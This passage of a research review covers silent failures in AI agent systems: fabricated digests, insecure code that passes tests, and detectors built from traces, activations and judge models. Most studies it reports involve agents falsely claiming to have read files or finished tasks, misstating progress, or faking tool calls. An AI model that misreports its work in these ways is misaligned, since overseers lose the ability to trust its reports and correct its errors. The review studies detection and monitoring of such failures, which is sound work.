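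The fourth case comes from a health-care company's data platform, as described in Thoughtworks' *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability* (2026). Insurance analysts could ask an agent questions in plain English, and the agent turned them into database queries. A clinical reviewer asked how often patients with heart failure returned to hospital. She wanted only members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme, and only data since January 2024. The number that came back looked reasonable but contained three mistakes:

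- It included patients in the ordinary public scheme.
- It used an outdated list of diagnosis codes that left out newly added codes for heart failure.
- It started the period a year too early.

The automated evaluation missed all three mistakes because the query ran and the output looked plausible. The first and third added patients and the second left some out, so their effects may have partly cancelled out. Thoughtworks traced the problem to two layers owned by different teams, including a set of stored definitions that nobody had kept up to date, and concluded that "this wasn't a model hallucination".

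The failure was silent from when the agent returned the number until the reviewer noticed the mistakes. It also matches the definition of gray failure, since the user saw a problem that the automated check did not detect. A less expert user would probably have put the number in a report. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, uses the story to introduce its own method, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence of how common such failures are.

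### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* follows a personal assistant that sends messages through WhatsApp and Discord, runs about 40 scheduled jobs, and uses models from eight providers. The operator, who also wrote the study, recorded incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. The study counts the 22 that reached the live system, went on for some time while every automated indicator looked normal, and were fully investigated. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 rule-based checks by the end of the study.

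The operator sorted the incidents by how the error had escaped notice:

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computing environment | 1 | A standard text tool stopped at a malformed character and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A model left out one line of its output, and users received messages with the wrong text as the title |
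| Errors suppressed or stripped of their cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator as "Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned an error message into a news story |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished and tested daily job never ran because nobody added it to the schedule |

The environment quirks also played a part in six smaller events.

In the study, the silence lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The 13-hour case began when the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md, a file it was using for temporary notes. The surrounding software treated any text in that file as an instruction to answer with a short acknowledgement when nothing needed attention, and another program removed these acknowledgements from outgoing messages. Every component was working as designed, but users who wrote to the assistant got no visible reply for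 13 hours.

The 60-day case was a backup to an external drive that kept failing because the operating system denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. The operator tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty results, which the operator's software recorded as normal. The shop's researcher misread its empty search in much the same way.

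The range is approximate, since the study also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed. The study argues that how long a failure stays silent depends on how far the fault is from anything that observes it, and hardly at all on how complex the code is. The longest silences occurred in places that no test covered, such as operating-system permissions. However, the evidence is 22 incidents from one system, so the relationship is plausible but has not been measured.

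People found about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output as a user would. Typically, they noticed that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. The 70% is an estimate, since the study calls its shares qualitative and gives some of the others only as "high" or "rising". It also reflects an unusually attentive operator. Automated tests found almost none of the failures, as expected, because a fault that the tests caught would never have become a silent incident.

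### How an error page became a news story

One of the fabrication cases began in a nightly job that looked for common themes in about 290 saved notes. The job first used a model to summarise groups of notes, then used a model to combine the summaries into a digest for the user.

1. One of the notes contained a malformed character that the program had copied from a web page. The character interrupted the program while it was writing a request to the model, so it sent an incomplete request.
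2. The receiving software rejected the request with an "HTTP 400" error, which was correct.
3. The program that ran the first stage printed its error messages to the same channel as its results. The next program collected everything on that channel and stored it as if it were summaries.
4. The model in the second stage received a set of error messages and an instruction to find connections between them. It wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
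5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The notes contained no such crisis. The most important repair was a one-line code change that sent the error messages to a separate channel, where the second model could not read them.

The study calls this a "fail-plausible" failure and argues that it is worse than a gray failure. When a monitor misses a gray failure, its operator gets no information, whereas here the user received convincing false information. The user might have asked about a missing digest but had no reason to question a well-written one.

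Two of the other fabrication cases followed the same pattern. In one, the system stored an automatic alert in a chat history. When the user asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model responded to the alert and gave the user invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In the other, a model received a list of research papers relevant to the user's project and falsely announced that the project had released a new version.

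The fourth case weakens the study's claim that this mechanism is specific to systems built on language models. When the model that was supposed to write a weekly review returned no response, an ordinary program filled the page with leftover headings and recorded the model as the author. The page looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. Simple software can therefore produce convincing false output, although language models make it much easier to produce.

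### What the audit could and could not catch

The system's daily audit consisted of rule-based checks, such as comparing the list of jobs that should exist with the schedule actually running. The operator reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the audit could have caught each one beforehand, and whether the checks added afterwards would stop the same kind of fault from returning.

| Result | Incidents out of 15 |
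|---|---|
| Audit would have caught the fault beforehand | 0 |
| Audit would have given a partial warning | 2 |
| New checks would at least half block a recurrence | 13 |

In 12 of the 15 cases, the audit missed the fault because nobody had thought to check for anything like it. The study concludes that audits prevent past failures from recurring but do not predict new ones.

The conclusion is sensible, but the 0% is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The study included only incidents that stayed silent while the automated checks passed. Any fault the audit caught early would not be among the 15, so the 0% does not show what share of all faults the audit prevents.

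The 87% (13 of 15) has a different weakness, since the operator was judging checks written with those same incidents in mind. A separate exercise, in which the operator deliberately introduced 16 faults, is more convincing, although ten of the faults repeated known incidents. The audit missed some faults on the first run and caught all 16 only after the operator added checks for the gaps.

The operator also found a problem in the audit itself, but only after breaking something on purpose and seeing that a new check did not respond. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in the wrong field, so 67 checks had run empty code and passed every day for months. The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of a monitoring system, because a check that never fires may not be testing anything.

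All these results come from one system on one computer. The operator and Claude classified the incidents together, and no independent person repeated the classification. Claude had also helped build the system, and it drafted the paper under the operator's supervision. The incident reports and code are public, so others can check the counts, but the judgments about causes are harder to verify. The study also includes only failures that someone eventually found, which biases any failure rate based on such records. Failures still silent in June 2026 may have lasted longer than 60 days and had different causes.

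### Security flaws that passed the tests

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for silent failures in a controlled test of seven agent frameworks (software packages for building agents or teams of agents) on 150 programming tasks. In 85 tasks the agents had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in 65 they had to repair a known vulnerability in a real open-source project. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers removed 20 runs without valid output, which left 1,030 traces.

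The researchers checked whether each piece of code was valid and passed the available tests, then ran a security scanner and scored how easily an attacker might exploit the code. In 252 cases, the code passed the tests but looked unsafe on at least one security check. The researchers read these cases and confirmed 170 as silent failures, including 39 in which the evidence of a flaw was less direct.

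In one example, a program built a command from a user's input and ran it, so an attacker could insert commands of their own. The agent renamed some variables and added a check on the length of the input but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed.

The 170 failures were of three kinds:

- In 82 cases (48%), the agent left out a necessary defence, most often by keeping a dangerous function from the original code.
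- In 52 cases (31%), it introduced a new vulnerability.
- In 36 cases (21%), it added a defence that an attacker could get round.

The researchers rated 22 of the flaws as critical. The weak defences had the highest average exploitability score, although the score comes from a formula the researchers designed, not from real attacks. A weak defence may also reassure a reviewer who sees that the code contains some protection.

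In this study, "silent" means that the functional tests missed a flaw. The study had no operator who could have noticed it. A company that ran the same security scanner before every release would catch some of these flaws, so those failures would no longer be silent even though the agents were the same.

The 170 failures are about 17% of the traces, but this is not an estimate of how often coding agents fail silently, because the researchers chose the later tasks to find more examples of particular patterns and used a model well behind the best available in 2026. Their scanner and score will also have missed some flaws, so these traces could contain more than 170 failures.

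### How the flaws moved between agents

Four of the frameworks in the study by Bai and colleagues ran teams of agents with roles such as planner, architect, engineer and reviewer. These teams produced 115 of the 170 silent failures. The researchers read each trace and identified the first agent whose output showed the flaw:

| Where the flaw began | Missing defence | Weak defence | New flaw | Total |
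|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 22 | 9 | 0 | 31 |
| Architect | 22 | 6 | 28 | 56 |
| Code written without a later review | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Other code-writing steps | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Patterns involving quality assurance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All team failures | 54 | 20 | 41 | 115 |

About three quarters of the flaws (87 of 115) began with the planner or architect. In one trace, the task was to let users read files from a server. The planner split the task into reading the file and formatting the response but did not mention that users must stay inside a safe folder. The engineer followed the plan and left out the restriction. The reviewer checked that the program did everything in the plan and approved it.

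The counting rule probably exaggerates the planner's and architect's share, because a missing defence counts as visible as soon as the first agent fails to mention it, even if a competent engineer would have added it without being told. A second person independently coded 35 cases, with substantial agreement on which flaws were real and what kind they were, but this check did not cover which agent was responsible.

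The study shows that reviewers can miss serious security flaws, but it can't show what share they miss. Reviewers rarely flagged the flaws in the 170 cases, but those cases include only flaws that survived to the final code. If a reviewer had spotted a flaw and the engineer had fixed it, the case would not appear in the table. Similarly, the shop couldn't work out from customer complaints alone what share of errors its checker misses.

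The team frameworks had about 29 silent failures each, compared with 18 for each single-agent framework. Most of the difference came from newly introduced flaws. Two of the team frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, also wrote unrequested configuration files and build scripts, and some of the new flaws were in those files. The comparison does not prove that teams are less secure, because a framework whose code often fails the ordinary tests has fewer chances to fail silently.

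Different frameworks also tended to make the same mistakes. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven frameworks produced a silent failure with the same type of vulnerability, and these cases made up 107 of the 170 silent failures. On four of those tasks, six frameworks shared the same type. The shared model is a likely cause, but the frameworks also received the same tasks and nearly identical prompts, and Bai and colleagues could not separate these causes. Until someone repeats the test with different models, an operator should not assume that a reviewer running on the same model as the engineer will catch what the engineer missed.

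## What agents' reports of their own work are worth

When the shop's researcher finishes a search, the orchestrator usually learns of it from a message the researcher wrote. The writer sees the same message but not the searches behind it.

Many agent frameworks rely on an agent's own messages to determine when work is over. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined how 17 widely used frameworks determine when to stop. Thirteen stop on a signal that the model generates, such as a set phrase, a call to a "finish" tool, or a turn without tool calls. Three use the software's own state or a fixed step limit, and one had too little documentation to classify. The researchers picked the frameworks by hand, so the count shows that the practice is common but not exactly how common. They also read the source code of OpenHands, a program for running coding agents. It records a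 run as finished whenever the agent replies with text and no tool call, even though it has a separate status for stuck agents.

### Four reports of the same search

Suppose the researcher has searched for "Vortex Labs" once and got nothing. It could report this in at least four ways:

| Kind of report | Message | Compared with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of success | "I searched by brand and by product name. No match." | The researcher never searched by product name |
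| Undisclosed gap | "The brand search returned no products." | True, but the message leaves out that the researcher tried only one spelling |
| Unsupported assurance | "The shop does not carry this brand." | One empty search cannot establish this |
| Honest admission of failure | "I couldn't settle this. I tried one spelling and got nothing." | Accurate, and the next agent knows what to check |

An agent overclaims when it reports doing more, or succeeding more fully, than it did. The false claim in the table is the clearest example. An unsupported assurance, such as the note that misled the shop's customer, is harder to classify because it can turn out to be true. An agent can make any of these reports without intending to deceive.

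### Reviews that left files unread

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how often agents misreport how much they have read. They gave 12 models five review jobs:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a check of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files)
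- a review of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 documents)

Each model did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code jobs, for a total of 1,140 runs. This is a benchmark, but the proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, such as Claude Code and Codex. The files for each job also fit within those models' context windows.

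The researchers judged each run in two steps. A program first searched the tool results for lines unique to one file, and generously counted a file as read if even one such line had reached the agent or one of its helpers. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's final report and a list of the files the agent had and had not touched. It recorded a false claim only if the agent had explicitly claimed a full reading in the report.

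In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file untouched. The table covers only those incomplete runs, and "misleading" combines undisclosed gaps with false claims:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Undisclosed gap | False claim | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
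| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| All | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

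In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. In another, GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report, listing the 74 proofs it had read line by line and naming a group of 113 unread ones as the main gap.

The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91% of them. It is therefore consistent, but it could be repeating the same mistake. Most disagreements were over whether a run involved a false claim or an undisclosed gap, so the combined figure of 80% is more reliable than the separate figures for each.

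The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proofs job, where the defects were hard to find. The false claims therefore didn't cause the misses, but they leave the reader with no reason to check the files again.

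Smyth and colleagues designed large, tedious jobs because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their rates apply to long reviews and are probably too high for the shop's researcher, which makes a few searches per task. They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but did not test this.

### When agents pass the reading to helpers

An orchestrator could try to fix the problem by dividing the files among more agents. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six of the models in 1,200 further runs. The agent had to use subagents (helpers it starts itself) in half of the runs and work alone in the other half.

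| | Alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46% | 31% |

The researchers conclude from the fourth row that subagents do not improve honesty. The last row, derived from their counts, matters more to an orchestrator. With subagents, the orchestrator would receive a third fewer misleading reports because fewer reviews would be incomplete, but it could rarely identify the incomplete reviews from their reports.

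The judge saw only the main agent's final report, so the experiment can't show whether a false claim began with a subagent or in the main agent's summary. Both are plausible. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Work reports in real software projects

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies agents at work outside a benchmark, using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public code repositories. The developers had agreed to logging, so they are probably early adopters, and the collection contains no private company code.

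The researchers started from 1,221 passages that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate self-reports. They kept a claim only if a user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted or corrected it. Two of them compared each claim with the conversation and tool records and sorted the claims independently, with substantial agreement. They set aside 56 claims that the records could not settle and classified the other 339:

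| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated the success of the task | 235 | 69.3% |
| It misreported an observation, such as a count or a test result | 45 | 13.3% |
| It gave an unproven cause or an incorrect technical rule | 42 | 12.4% |
| It credited work or evidence to the wrong file, version or source | 28 | 8.3% |

A few claims fall into more than one row. In one of the 235 cases, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change awaiting a project's approval. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a contributor's copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded to the main one. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. An orchestrator looking for signs of success would have found passing tests and a completed upload.

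The 69.3% is a share of claims that a user caught and the agent conceded, so it does not measure how often agents overstate success. Such a collection is also more likely to include errors that users can see, such as a feature that still crashes, than wrong explanations that nobody tests.

A separate sample gives a better estimate of how often reports are wrong. Yang and colleagues drew 435 work reports at random from other sessions and checked them whether or not anyone had complained. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%), and three or more in 57. They did not count claims they could not settle from the records, so the true share may be higher. But a report with one wrong detail among ten counts the same as a false "Done", and the task may have succeeded even when the report was wrong.

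### How well a detector finds such claims

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records from before it. They compared it with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims. Both worked on 2,356 claims from the random sample. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged, of 484 unfaithful claims | Wrongly flagged, of 1,872 faithful claims |
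|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 (87%) | 42 (2.2%) |
| Simple request | 289 (60%) | 78 (4.2%) |

About 91% of FaithDetector's flags were correct. In one false alarm, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file, and the detector flagged the claim because the agent had never checked that the file existed. The command normally creates that file, so the researchers accepted the claim.

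The results are strong, but the test favoured the detector. It left out claims that the researchers could not settle. The detector's designers also drew up the categories and checked the answers, and they acknowledge that their labels and the detector may share errors. The detector needs the records as well as the report, so an agent that receives only another agent's message could not use it.

### Two agents that use a computer

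*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A program checks the result of each of the 361 tasks. The stronger agent is a pipeline built on the model qwen3.7-plus, and the weaker is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
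| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were correct | 267 (80.7%) | 96 (44.9%) |
| Admissions of failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's claims of completion are correct more often than the weaker agent's, but they give an orchestrator almost no information. The stronger agent solved 80.3% of all tasks and 80.7% of the tasks it claimed to have completed. A claim from the weaker agent raises the chance of success from 31% to 45%. For the stronger agent, the length of the run is a more useful signal than the claim itself. Its claims were correct 88% of the time within ten steps and 41% of the time after more than fifty.

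Two agents are too few to establish the trend Kumar and colleagues describe, in which greater capability improved the agent's work but removed its willingness to report trouble. Any two agents of unequal ability will differ in how often they admit failure, and the more capable one may admit it less often even if capability isn't the reason.

These two also differ in their makers, training and design. The stronger one has a first stage that looks for impossible tasks, and it correctly refused 20 of them before the main agent began. These refusals are honest reports that a task can't be done, but the table's zero doesn't include them. The weaker agent made no claim of success in 147 runs, and 147 runs reached the limit of 100 steps. If these are mostly the same runs, most of its 142 admissions came when it had no steps left, which is weaker evidence of candour than stopping early to ask for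 help.

The file-review study is a better test of the idea because it used three Claude models and three GPT models of different strengths. Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability within either family on how often an incomplete review came with a misleading report.

### Progress reports in the middle of a task

An orchestrator may also need to know how far an agent has got. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents report this accurately on τ²-bench, a later version of the simulated customer-service benchmark τ-bench, mainly with telecom problems. The agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. To find the correct tag, the researchers replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulation and read its state.

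| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (wrapper removed) | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (wrapper removed) | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

Among the models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong but readable tags named a stage that comes before any action, and the rest marked the task complete too early. An orchestrator that relied on an outdated tag might order the same change twice. GPT-6 Astra's tags were outdated mainly at the end, when it often reported a task as unfinished after it was complete. Some of these cases are arguable, because the benchmark counts a transfer to a human as completion, while the model may have reserved the completion tag for solved problems.

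One of the scripted tests resembles a handoff between agents. The researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and told the agent that another system was responsible for the unfinished step. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the same amount of work remained. The researchers made both changes at once, so the test can't separate their effects. Still, it suggests that an agent may report a whole task as complete because another system is responsible for the rest.

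### The reports that never arrive

Accuracy figures like these depend on which reports are counted. Four of the 11 models that did the full telecom test sent a tag at no more than about 10% of the points where one was due, and Wang and colleagues left them out of their analysis of wrong tags. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in a data format that the strict parser rejected, so its strict score was 0% at every stage. The table shows its scores after the researchers removed the wrapper.

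An orchestrator that ignores missing or unreadable reports applies the same kind of filter. Suppose the shop's researcher is due to send 100 reports. It sends readable reports for all 60 easy searches, and 57 are correct. It sends only ten readable reports for the 40 hard searches, and five are correct. The orchestrator sees 70 reports, of which 62 (89%) are correct. That rate is a poor guide to the other 30 because they all come from hard searches.

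Missing reports do seem to cluster in this way. In a second, scripted test by Wang and colleagues, models most often left out the tag, or called a tool instead of sending it, when they had an action to take. Completed runs are also a selected group, so a high score for reports made at completion leaves out the runs that went wrong earlier. The quality scores agents give themselves to win tasks have the same weakness if the operator checks only the winners.

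### Taking the status from the environment

A safer design takes a task's status from the databases, files and services that the agent is supposed to change. In the pull-request case, an orchestrator could check which version of the code the pull request contained and whether it still had conflicts. In one telecom run that Wang and colleagues describe, a GPT model called the finish tool even though the measured connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second and the task required at least 200. A rule comparing those two numbers would have kept the run going.

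The argument for this design is that the state of a database does not depend on what the agent concluded. An agent that misreads an empty search will usually repeat the mistake in its report, so reading the report more carefully won't help.

Someone has to write such a check for each type of task, which is probably why so many frameworks rely on the model's signal. The check must also test the right thing. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" after a real health check that had tested the previous version of the software. The agent must also be unable to alter the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

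The design doesn't work when the state of the environment can't be used to check the agent's work. A database can confirm a refund, but not whether the shop's agent was right to tell a customer that a card would suit her needs. For a review, the tool calls show which files the agent opened but not whether it understood them. Agents in the file-review study reported only 83% of the planted defects whose evidence they had read in full. In the proofs job, some agents restated a faulty step in its correct form and then certified it.

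In such cases an orchestrator can still separate what the records show from what the agent concluded. Yang and colleagues propose that each report cite the evidence for its claims and list what remains unchecked, although nobody has tested whether this improves the recipients' decisions. The shop's orchestrator would then record "one search, no results, other spellings untried" instead of "brand not stocked". It would keep the task open until someone had checked the catalogue or, with less certainty, a second model had judged the run.

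## Detecting silent failures from execution records

When no database or file shows whether a task succeeded, a detector can still read the trace and flag suspect runs for a person to check. Most of the detectors below read the whole trace after the run ends, though some can raise an alarm earlier.

### Three kinds of detector

A trained classifier learns from past runs that someone has labelled as failed or successful. The operator turns each run's trace into a list of numbers, such as how many tool calls it contains and how long the run took. A program then looks for combinations of these numbers that separate failed runs from successful ones, and uses them to score new runs. One common program, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. A classifier needs plenty of labelled failures, and it will reproduce any mistakes in the labels.

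A distance-based detector needs only known good runs and flags any new run that lies too far from them. Support vector data description (SVDD), for example, draws a tight boundary around the good runs and flags whatever falls outside it. This suits an operator who has few known failures, but it can flag correct runs that are unusual and miss wrong runs that look ordinary.

A model as judge reads the transcript itself. It needs no past examples, but every check costs a model call.

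All three methods would have difficulty detecting the failure in the shop's run. Its trace contains one valid search, no errors and a short, clear note. A classifier would catch it only if someone had labelled similar runs as failures. A distance-based detector would probably classify it as normal, because many correct runs also consist of one search. A judge would have to infer that the catalogue might spell the brand differently.

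### Two teams of agents at IBM

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers and distance-based detectors on two multi-agent systems built for the purpose. One answers questions about the stock market with three agents and nine tools, and the other researches and writes documents with nine agents and six tools. To get varied traces from the stock-market system, they combined 525 user requests with three models and three system prompts that ranged from vague to strict. They collected a smaller set of 894 traces from the writing system.

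They reduced each trace to 16 features, which covered token use, timing, the path through agents and tools, the prompts, and the model. A script labelled a trace as anomalous if any of these was true:

- An agent or tool ran more than once.
- The trace contained a logged error.
- The run departed from the path that an expert had set out for that request.

The paper gives the size of the stock-market dataset as 4,275 traces, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous traces add up to 4,725, which is also 525 × 3 × 3. Someone probably swapped two digits. The published scores fit a test set of 709 traces, or 15% of 4,725, and they correspond to these counts:

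| Detector and team | Accuracy | Anomalies flagged | Normal traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, stock market | 98.0% | 425 of 438 | 1 of 271 |
| SVDD, stock market | 96.5% | 422 of 438 | 9 of 271 |
| XGBoost, writing | 94.8% | 85 of 86 | 6 of 49 |
| SVDD, writing | 89.6% | 84 of 86 | 12 of 49 |

Accuracy overstates how well the detectors work here because most of the traces were anomalous. A program that flagged every trace would have scored 62% on the stock-market test and 64% on the writing test. SVDD reached almost 90% accuracy on the writing test but wrongly flagged a quarter of the normal traces.

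### What the IBM labels measured

The bigger problem is that the detectors received much of the same information as the labelling script. Their features included the total number of steps and the number of different steps. If the total is higher, a step was repeated, which is almost exactly the script's rule for a repeated call. Counts of steps, tools and agents were also among the most influential features for both XGBoost and SVDD. The 98% therefore shows mainly that a classifier can reconstruct the labelling rules, and is little evidence that it can find wrong answers.

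The rules are a poor guide to failure. In the retail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the Vortex Labs cards because it searched again after an empty result. The IBM script would label that run anomalous because it used the search tool twice. If the expert had expected one search, the script would label as normal a run that searched once and misinformed the customer.

Logged errors are hardly silent either, and 1,245 of the stock-market traces contained a logged error. Pathak and colleagues list answers with missing details among silent failures, but they did not label any traces for them, and nobody compared the final answers with correct ones.

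SVDD also missed all 13 of the stock-market anomalies that XGBoost missed. Missed anomalies tended to be short runs that left the expected path without repeating a call or logging an error. The researchers describe them as strong examples of silent failures, and they resemble the shop's mistake more closely than anything else in the data.

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann et al., 2026) reports that other researchers could not relabel the traces because IBM had not released them by September 2026. The benchmark avoids the labelling problem by having teams of agents solve puzzles in simulated escape rooms, where a program can determine the correct result of every action. *MAADBench* compares 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of them wrong. XGBoost, trained with labels, reached an AUROC of 0.88. The best detector trained only on normal actions reached 0.70, and Google's Gemma models, which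 were given no examples, scored between 0.54 and 0.60.

In the IBM study, SVDD did nearly as well as XGBoost. The gap was much wider in the escape rooms, which suggests that known good runs are a weaker substitute for labelled failures when the labels depend on correctness. The comparison is loose because Ma and colleagues scored single actions instead of whole runs.

### Reading the agent's activations

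In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried a different source of evidence: activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Their dataset, SILENT-Bench, uses the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and its database check. Their main detection test covers 660 runs of a single agent built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, of which only 64 succeeded. They trained the detector on these 64 trusted successes, without any labelled failures.

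1. Just before the agent acts, the software records the activations in the model's last layer, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. It calculates the average and standard deviation of each number over all steps of the trusted runs.
3. For each step of a new run, it works out how many standard deviations each number lies from its average. The distance of the step is the square root of the average squared deviation.
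4. The run's score is the distance of its most unusual step.
5. The operator sets a cut-off, for example the score that 10% of trusted runs exceed, and flags runs above it.

If a model had only two such numbers, one and three standard deviations from their respective averages, the distance would be √((1 + 9) ÷ 2), or about 2.2. When the researchers scored a trusted run, they left it out of the averages so that it was not compared with itself.

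| Signal | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.65–0.78 |
| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 | 0.59–0.75 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.56–0.72 |
| Similarity to the text of trusted runs | 0.551 | 0.48–0.62 |
| Model as judge | 0.433 | 0.36–0.50 |

Activations clearly beat transcript length and text similarity. Their lead over step count is less certain, because the intervals overlap and the planned tests did not include that comparison. Activations scored only slightly higher than step count on airline tasks (0.783 to 0.769), but much higher on retail tasks (0.794 to 0.585). Any operator with a trace can count steps, so a more elaborate detector should have to beat that baseline.

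Many of the failed runs contained a failed tool call, which an operator could spot without a detector. Naagarajan and Streif therefore repeated the test on runs without any tool error, using a partly different set of 73 failures and 62 successes. The activation detector's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.624, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.72. The researchers call the lower figure the "honest headline" for failures with no surface signal, and it is the more relevant one for the shop.

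The agent in the main test also failed about 90% of its tasks, mostly by stopping early, often with a transfer to a human. A better agent may fail in other ways. A further test used school-level arithmetic problems, where a silent failure was a confident wrong answer. The activation detector scored between 0.63 and 0.81 across four models, so it can detect these mistakes, but not consistently.

Text similarity was sensitive to which model played the customer. Its score was 0.805 in an earlier set of runs with GPT-4o as the customer, but fell to 0.547 with a smaller open model, even though the agent was the same and generated text in the same way. The activation detector's score barely changed. A text-based detector that does well in a simulation may therefore do much worse with real customers.

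### Judges and confident endings

SILENT-Bench used Mistral-Small-24B as a judge to classify whether each run had failed. The model labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and ranking them by the probability it assigned to failure still separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. The transcript did not show the final state of the database, and in some tasks the correct outcome was to change nothing, so a successful run could end with the same polite transfer as a failed one. This result is weak evidence against judges in general because it comes from one small model with one prompt.

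*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) ran a broader test for false success, in which an agent tells the customer that a task is done when the database shows otherwise. The test covered 9,876 published runs of eight models on τ²-bench, of which 1,730 had failed. A search for phrases such as "successfully" and "your refund" labelled 616 of the failures as false successes, and a manual check of 200 failures agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

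Five judge models then assessed a sample of 295 runs with five different prompts. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65 AUROC at telling false successes from real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.640, when it did not see the agent's closing message, and 0.576 when it did. Judges tended to rate a run as more complete when the agent sounded confident, whatever had happened in the run. Providing the full task specification did not raise the best score, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with it.

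Advani presents a second benchmark, AppWorld, as confirmation, because the best judge there scored only 0.54. But that test contained no successful runs, so a perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time. Half of the agents had claimed success and half had admitted failure. The score therefore measures whether judges rate false claims as worse than honest admissions, not whether they can tell failed runs from successful ones.

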